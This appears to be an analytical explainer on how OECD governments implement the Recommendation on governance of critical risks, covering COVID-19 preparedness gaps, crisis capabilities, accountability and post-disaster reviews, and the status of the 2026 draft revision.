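Before COVID-19 tested both systems, 24 of the 27 governments that answered the 2022 questionnaire had a pandemic response plan based on their risk assessment, according to the OECD. Most found the general measures in their plans useful, such as arrangements for communicating across government and informing the public. Nearly all plans also covered isolation, quarantine and vaccines, but about a third of respondents found these provisions less useful than the general ones.

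The OECD's explanation is that most plans assumed a pandemic would be influenza. This explanation fits vaccines fairly well, because manufacturers could update existing influenza vaccines every year, while no licensed vaccine for a human coronavirus existed in 2019. It fits isolation and quarantine less well, because they are useful against many infections. Scale may have been the bigger problem there, since isolating a few hundred travellers takes quite different resources from confining a whole population.

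The plans often omitted travel restrictions, screening of travellers and repatriation of citizens. The OECD calls this surprising because international health rules cover these measures and the World Health Organization had published extensive guidance on them.

Governments improvised to fill the gaps, and most set up temporary bodies alongside their existing crisis structures. These bodies improved communication between sectors but made it less clear who was responsible for what. Nearly all Adherents quickly loosened rules on remote medical consultations. The United Kingdom passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, along with 70 pieces of secondary legislation that included new powers to detain people who might be infectious.

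Twenty of the 27 governments also reported that they could requisition resources from private companies in a crisis, a power that the Recommendation does not mention. France, for example, used an emergency law to allow the requisition of masks and other protective equipment. Requisition is a general capability because it works for masks, fuel or trucks. But it does not add to the supply, so it is a poor substitute for a stockpile when the whole country is short of something.

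The OECD examined 67 government evaluations from 18 countries, produced in the first 15 months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that preparedness was generally insufficient. Several countries also said that standard procedures were not enough and needed to be supplemented with cooperation between agencies, staff loans and emergency training. Only 11 of the evaluations looked at how well the health sector had prepared, so there is little early evidence on this central point.

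All this favours planning for general capabilities over planning for one scenario, but only up to a point. The general parts of the plans held up better, though some of the most useful capabilities had nothing to do with pandemic planning, and the resilience they provided was mostly luck. In an OECD survey, 22 of 34 governments already had the digital systems they needed for remote work, and households had broadband because they wanted it for other reasons.

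Even a health ministry that wants "general capability" needs a scenario with a number of patients and a duration to decide how many masks to buy. It is probably better to test the same stockpile or team against several scenarios, such as influenza, a coronavirus and a chemical accident, and to fund first whatever helps in most of them. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Ciaran Martin, Hester Kan and Maximillian Fink similarly asked which capabilities the United Kingdom would want in the next long emergency, whatever its cause, in a report on the first six months of COVID-19 in five countries.

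### Sense making and exercises

In March 2020 the Polish government created a mapping system to track the COVID-19 epidemic, including people in quarantine and vacant hospital beds. Officials later adapted it for national security, using it to follow refugee flows from Ukraine and monitor fuel reserves. The United Kingdom has set up a National Situation Centre, which matches public and private data to the risks in its national assessment so that officials can find missing data before a crisis.

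Ministers need more than data to decide what to do. Austria's GECKO commission brought together scientists and practitioners, who usually advised the government every two weeks during the pandemic and published summaries of their conclusions. In the OECD survey, 24 of 27 governments had arrangements for mobilising this kind of expertise. The OECD still found that governments have trouble acknowledging and communicating uncertainty, which is a large part of what sense making is for.

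Exercises could have exposed some of these weaknesses earlier. Before COVID-19, 68% of respondents had held exercises to test their pandemic plans. Of those, only two-fifths included ministers and less than a third included the head of government, although these leaders would have to decide whether to close schools and borders. Fewer than half of respondents had practised communicating measures to the public, and even fewer had practised obtaining scientific advice. Trade unions were invited least often, though the OECD suggests that their members could have pointed out in advance what health workers, drivers and supermarket staff would face.

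Training in crisis management is now available to decision makers in all 27 countries, up from 22 before the pandemic. Busy ministers may not attend it, and the OECD still wants political leaders to take part more often.

### Scaling up and recovery

When a crisis exceeds the capacity of the usual emergency services, the Council recommends that one designated authority draw resources from other departments, companies, universities and voluntary groups. These groups should train together and use compatible equipment. During the pandemic, Canada reassigned hundreds of federal public servants to tasks such as contact tracing. Germany has more than 1.8 million volunteers in civil protection and relief work, some of them trained to operate heavy machinery or emergency generators. Untrained volunteers are harder to use well, and France and the United Kingdom built online platforms to match them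 with suitable tasks.

Countries can also get help from abroad, but the OECD found that international co-operation remains one of the least developed and least exercised parts of crisis management. All respondents exchange knowledge with other countries, which takes few resources. Sharing personnel and equipment is easier in some disasters than in others. In 2022 several EU countries sent firefighters to Greece before the wildfire season began, which made sense because they were unlikely to need all of them at home at once. In a pandemic, however, every country needs masks at the same time. Mutual aid is therefore least dependable in crises like COVID-19, and countries that rely on it need some reserves of their own.

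The last part of Principle 4, on recovery, recommends that governments rebuild in ways that reduce future risk, and that they pay out money transparently to guard against corruption. These aims can conflict with the wishes of people who have lost their homes, who usually want them rebuilt quickly and in the same place. Arrangements made in advance help, such as the United States' standing framework, which divides recovery support into six functions, including housing, health and infrastructure.

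Most Adherents ran the bulk of their COVID-19 recovery outside their crisis management systems. The European Union's recovery fund of EUR 750 billion, for example, supported the economy and the digital transition. The OECD is concerned that this separation could miss a rare chance to strengthen crisis capabilities with the same money. The concern is reasonable, although civil protection agencies may not be well suited to running an economic stimulus. A more modest step would be to give these agencies a say in projects that affect them, so that a hospital built with recovery money, for instance, has room for extra beds.

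## Transparency, accountability, learning from crises and the revision of the text

Under Principle 5, governments should be open about how they reach decisions on risk, and should study each disaster to handle the next one better. The OECD Council recommends that they publish risk information and explain the assumptions behind their analyses, so that outsiders can see where the uncertainty comes from. Some intelligence has to stay secret, but governments should still share their methods. An interior ministry could explain how it scores terrorist threats, for example, without identifying its informants. Governments should also make trade-offs explicit across the whole range of critical risks, which in practice means acknowledging that funding a flood barrier leaves less money for hospital beds.

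The Council says transparency will make people accept decisions more readily and limit the damage to governments' reputations. The second implementation report gives a better reason for it, which is that landowners and residents need to see the evidence behind a land-use rule or a protective barrier so that they can contest it. Outsiders sometimes find mistakes, but a government that publishes only to win acceptance has little reason to release the analyses most likely to contain them.

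### What governments publish

In the 2022 survey, 8 of 27 governments said they publish the evidence behind their assessments of critical risks, 11 said they publish it in part, and 6 said they do not. Governments are more open about natural hazards than about industrial accidents or terrorism, which is understandable, since publishing information about natural hazards does not make them more likely.

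Withholding information about threats is harder to justify when it is kept from the companies that might be attacked. Yet only a third of the governments in the 2022 survey shared information about terrorist threats with operators of critical infrastructure. The OECD notes that operators in many countries carry out their own risk analyses. These are of limited help, because a power company can study its own substations without learning of a plot that the intelligence services are following.

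Of the 27 governments, 21 shared the results of their pandemic risk assessments with officials across government before COVID-19, but only 11 shared them with the voluntary sector, even though pandemic plans relied on volunteers. The OECD suggests that wider circulation might have led someone to ask whether the assessments underestimated the damage. This is plausible, since a charity that delivers meals could have asked how many households would need them and for how long.

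The OECD also suggests that publishing the assessments in advance might have increased public confidence, but this is less certain. It cites evidence that people who trust their government are more likely to follow its advice, which does not show that disclosure creates trust. An assessment that revealed a shortage of masks might well have reduced trust, at least at first. Publication would still have been worthwhile if the embarrassment had led the government to buy more masks.

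Portugal goes further than most countries by including a summary of its national risk assessment in public consultations on civil protection plans, where citizens have at least 30 days to comment.

Few countries have a public database of losses from all kinds of disaster. Canada's covers more than 1,000 events since 1900. Such records let outsiders check, for instance, whether a flood that planners expect once a century has happened three times in 20 years. They are hard to compile because local authorities often lack the capacity to collect accurate figures, and losses from simultaneous disasters are easy to count twice.

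### Holding officials to account

Accountability means that officials face consequences if they fail in their duties, while learning means that plans improve. The OECD is right to treat the two as separate functions, because officials who expect punishment may hide the mistakes that others most need to know about. The European database of major chemical accidents, eMARS, leaves out company names and locations because its organisers think a culture of blame would greatly reduce reporting.

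Only 12 of the 27 governments had a body responsible for accountability in managing critical risks. Most governments rely on elections instead. But voters rarely notice when a barrier prevents a flood, and if the barrier fails, the ministers who cut its maintenance budget may already have left office.

Most of the 12 bodies are parliamentary committees or internal oversight offices, and few have strong powers. Six can hold formal inquiries and summon witnesses, five can refer complaints to courts, and one can fine an agency. Otherwise they mostly issue advice and directives, which agencies can often ignore without penalty. They also tend to investigate poor preparation or response, and seldom a failure to prevent the disaster.

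The OECD regards the lack of fines as a weakness, but a fine is an odd penalty for a public agency because it moves money between public accounts and leaves the agency with less to spend on equipment such as pumps.

Latvia's State Audit Office was useful without imposing a fine. In 2022 it found that requests for money for emergency reserves had gone unfunded for four years, so the country had to obtain protective equipment through the defence sector during the pandemic. Fining the civil protection service would have punished the wrong people, since the main failure was in the budget.

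Prosecutions of senior officials are rare. In one country, apparently France, a special tribunal charged the health minister with endangering lives by initially playing down COVID-19, but a higher court eventually dismissed the charges. After earthquakes in Mexico in 2017 and Türkiye in 2023, the authorities detained private building contractors suspected of breaking construction codes, rather than the officials responsible for enforcing them.

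Fraud is easier to prosecute than bad planning because it leaves a money trail. Three years after the United States passed its main pandemic relief law, investigators had examined 975 tax and money-laundering cases involving USD 3.2 billion of alleged fraud. Courts had sentenced 236 people to an average of 37 months in prison.

Korea grades each region for safety and publishes the results, which gives local politicians a reason to improve safety. But the grades are based on mostly everyday harms, such as fires, traffic accidents, crime and suicide, so a region could get the top grade and still be badly prepared for a major earthquake.

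### Inquiries with strong powers

The bushfires of 2019–20 in Australia burned more than 24 million hectares, destroyed over 3,000 homes and killed 33 people. In February 2020 the government set up a Royal Commission, a temporary public inquiry. The Royal Commissions Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) allows such commissions to summon witnesses, demand documents and use search warrants. Ignoring a summons is a criminal offence.

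The Royal Commission into National Natural Disaster Arrangements (2020) heard from more than 270 witnesses, received almost 80,000 pages of documents and over 1,750 public submissions, and reported in about eight months. It used its powers to learn, having made a "deliberate decision not to find fault".

The commissioners could compel people to testify but could not compel governments to act, and they left implementation to the bodies concerned. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Tabling the report of the Royal Commission into National Natural Disaster Arrangements* lists 14 of the 80 recommendations as being for the federal government alone, 23 for states and territories, 41 for both and 2 for other bodies. Australia's National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA), which tracks progress, counts 15 purely federal recommendations. Its *Royal Commission into National Natural Disaster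 Arrangements* reports that the responsible minister announced in December 2023 that all of these were complete. They make up less than a fifth of the total, and the federal government was assessing its own work, though outsiders can check such claims against the public list of recommendations. NEMA expected to publish a final report on all levels of government in 2026.

New Zealand asked who was at fault after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. The terms of reference for its Royal Commission included whether public agencies had failed in ways relevant to the attack, and the commission issued more than 47 summonses to current and former public employees. According to the OECD, the government accepted the findings and agreed in principle to all 44 recommendations.

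Belgium's parliamentary inquiry into the 2016 Brussels attacks also aimed both to identify responsibilities and to recommend reforms, and was separate from the criminal investigation. Its members had to keep evidence from closed sessions confidential, but they published their report. The Council recommends something similar for secret intelligence.

The OECD suggests that governments set up a public body to gather evidence, investigate causes, examine dereliction of duty and propose reforms. Such a body would combine learning from crises with holding officials accountable, which the OECD otherwise keeps apart. This could work if the body could compel evidence, as in New Zealand. Otherwise, it would depend on officials volunteering information that it might then use against them.

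### Are governments reviewing fewer disasters?

The OECD lists post-disaster reviews among the areas where implementation has slightly regressed. In 2016, 26 of 36 governments (72%) had carried out such reviews, compared with 15 of 27 (56%) in 2022.

However, the 2022 question was about crises other than COVID-19. Only 18 of the 26 governments that answered reported one with significant national effects in the previous five years, and governments without a crisis had nothing to review. If all 15 reviews came from those 18 governments, the share was 83%, higher than in 2016.

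That comparison is not quite fair either, because some of the 36 governments in 2016 may also have had no crisis to review, and the OECD does not give their number in its comparison. The survey figures therefore do not show whether the share rose or fell. If 31 or fewer governments had experienced a crisis, the 2016 share was at least 84%, slightly above the 2022 figure, but if 32 or more had, it was 81% or less.

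The figure of 18 may also be too low. In a separate table based partly on its own research, the OECD lists 28 countries that had an event of national significance other than COVID-19 between 2016 and 2023. If all 27 respondents had a crisis to review, the share would fall back to 56%. But the list covers a longer period than the survey question and includes some small events that a government could reasonably leave out, such as the tornado in Luxembourg that injured 19 people and the Swiss rockslide that killed eight hikers.

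The OECD adds that there were more disasters on average in 2017–2022 than in 2014–2016, which makes the drop in reviews look worse. But a few large countries could account for the increase, so the higher average does not mean that more countries were hit. Overall, the evidence that governments have become less willing to review disasters is weak.

The reported share of governments that published their reviews also fell, from 21 of 34 (62%) in 2016 to 11 of 27 (41%) in 2022. If all of these governments had carried out reviews, the fall among governments that did so was smaller, from 21 of 26 (81%) to 11 of 15 (73%). With only 15 governments in the second group, that difference is about one government.

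### What happens after a review

A bigger problem is that many governments do not follow up on their reviews. In 2022, 14 of the 27 used reviews to revise their emergency plans, but only 9 tracked whether the recommendations were carried out. Reviews also concentrate on the emergency response. Nineteen of 27 governments evaluate their response capabilities, but only 13 of 26 evaluate recovery measures, although recovery often involves large public payments.

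Governments can review their plans after an outbreak and still overlook a risk it revealed. Before COVID-19, 20 of the 27 governments had reviewed their pandemic plans because of outbreaks such as MERS, Zika and Ebola. Although MERS is a coronavirus disease, only 7 governments had assessed the risk of a coronavirus pandemic, so at least 13 had reviewed their plans without assessing that risk.

Korea learned more from its 2015 MERS outbreak, after which it made 48 policy reforms. By November 2020 it had about 600 testing centres and enough laboratory capacity for 110,000 tests a day. It did not close businesses or order people to stay at home until late 2020. The OECD links this success to the reforms, which probably explain much of it, though Korea also had a well-functioning health insurance system and plenty of medical staff. Having had the outbreak at home must have helped too, because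 ministers who have lived through an epidemic are easier to persuade to fund laboratories.

Governments can learn from disasters elsewhere through peer reviews, in which outside experts and officials from other countries examine their policies. Few have done so, although the OECD reports that funding was available for more reviews. Since 2017 only Colombia, Kazakhstan and Morocco have had an OECD-led review of their risk management, while Portugal and Tunisia had reviews led by the European Commission. Portugal used the results to update its national strategy for reducing disaster risk.

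### The draft revision

The OECD has also been reviewing the Recommendation. In the second report, it argued that a revised version could cover both the uses and the dangers of emerging technologies, address the supply chain weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed, and give more specific guidance on turning lessons from crises into reforms. According to the OECD, the first implementation report had already identified a gap in learning from past crises.

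The OECD held a public consultation on a draft from 13 January to 14 February 2026. Its five elements correspond roughly to the five principles of 2014:

| | 2014 principle | Element of the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A comprehensive approach that covers all hazards and looks across borders | A comprehensive approach that covers all hazards and involves the whole of society |
| 2 | Foresight, risk assessment and financial planning | Assessing risks and using the results to close gaps in capabilities |
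| 3 | Raising awareness and investing in prevention | Reducing disaster risk, keeping critical infrastructure running and securing supplies of essential goods |
| 4 | Capacity to adapt in a crisis by coordinating resources | Capacity to adapt to unanticipated national crises |
| 5 | Transparency, accountability and continuous learning | Transparency, accountability and continuous learning |

Security of supply gains the most prominence in the revision. In 2014 the OECD Council mentioned supply chains only to say that governments and companies should share information about them, and it recommended reserve capacity mainly for infrastructure. The shortages of masks and gas are a good reason for the change, but stockpiles are expensive, and a non-binding text cannot settle who pays for them.

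Covering unanticipated crises is a smaller change, because the Council had already recommended preparing for "unknown and unexpected risks" in the detail of Principle 4. The second element is more useful because it targets the main failure before COVID-19, which was that governments had assessed the danger but not bought what they needed. The OECD's summary of the draft omits financial planning, perhaps because the Council adopted a separate Recommendation on disaster finance in 2023.

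The fifth element looks unchanged, but according to the OECD the draft would also have governments "hold officials accountable for failure to carry out responsibilities". The OECD says the Recommendation would "continue" to include this, but although the heading of Principle 5 in the 2014 text mentions accountability, none of the clauses below it covers consequences for officials who fail. This provision may be the draft's most important addition, especially as most governments lack a body that could apply it.

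The OECD would also regularly review the revised text and report on it to the Council, much as the 2014 text already provides.

### Status of the revision

The Public Governance Committee must approve the draft before it goes to the Council. The OECD consultation page, now marked as closed, still contains the words "if adopted". At the ministerial Council meeting of 3 and 4 June 2026, ministers welcomed a new Recommendation on quantum technologies, but the OECD's (2026) summary of outcomes does not mention critical risks. The revision has not necessarily failed, because the Council can also adopt texts at its ordinary meetings.

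Still, the process has been slower than in 2014, when the Council adopted the original less than ten weeks after the consultation closed. The 2023 disaster-finance text took about six months.

For that text, the OECD also published a reply to commenters. The *Consultation Feedback Response* reports seven submissions, from insurance and professional associations, organisations working on disaster finance in developing countries, and individuals. For the critical-risks draft, the OECD invited comments by email in English or French and said only that it "may" publish them. The consultation page includes neither comments nor a reply. Publishing both would fit Principle 5 and show whether anyone had objected to the clause on holding officials accountable. The 2014 text remains current until the Council adopts a revision.
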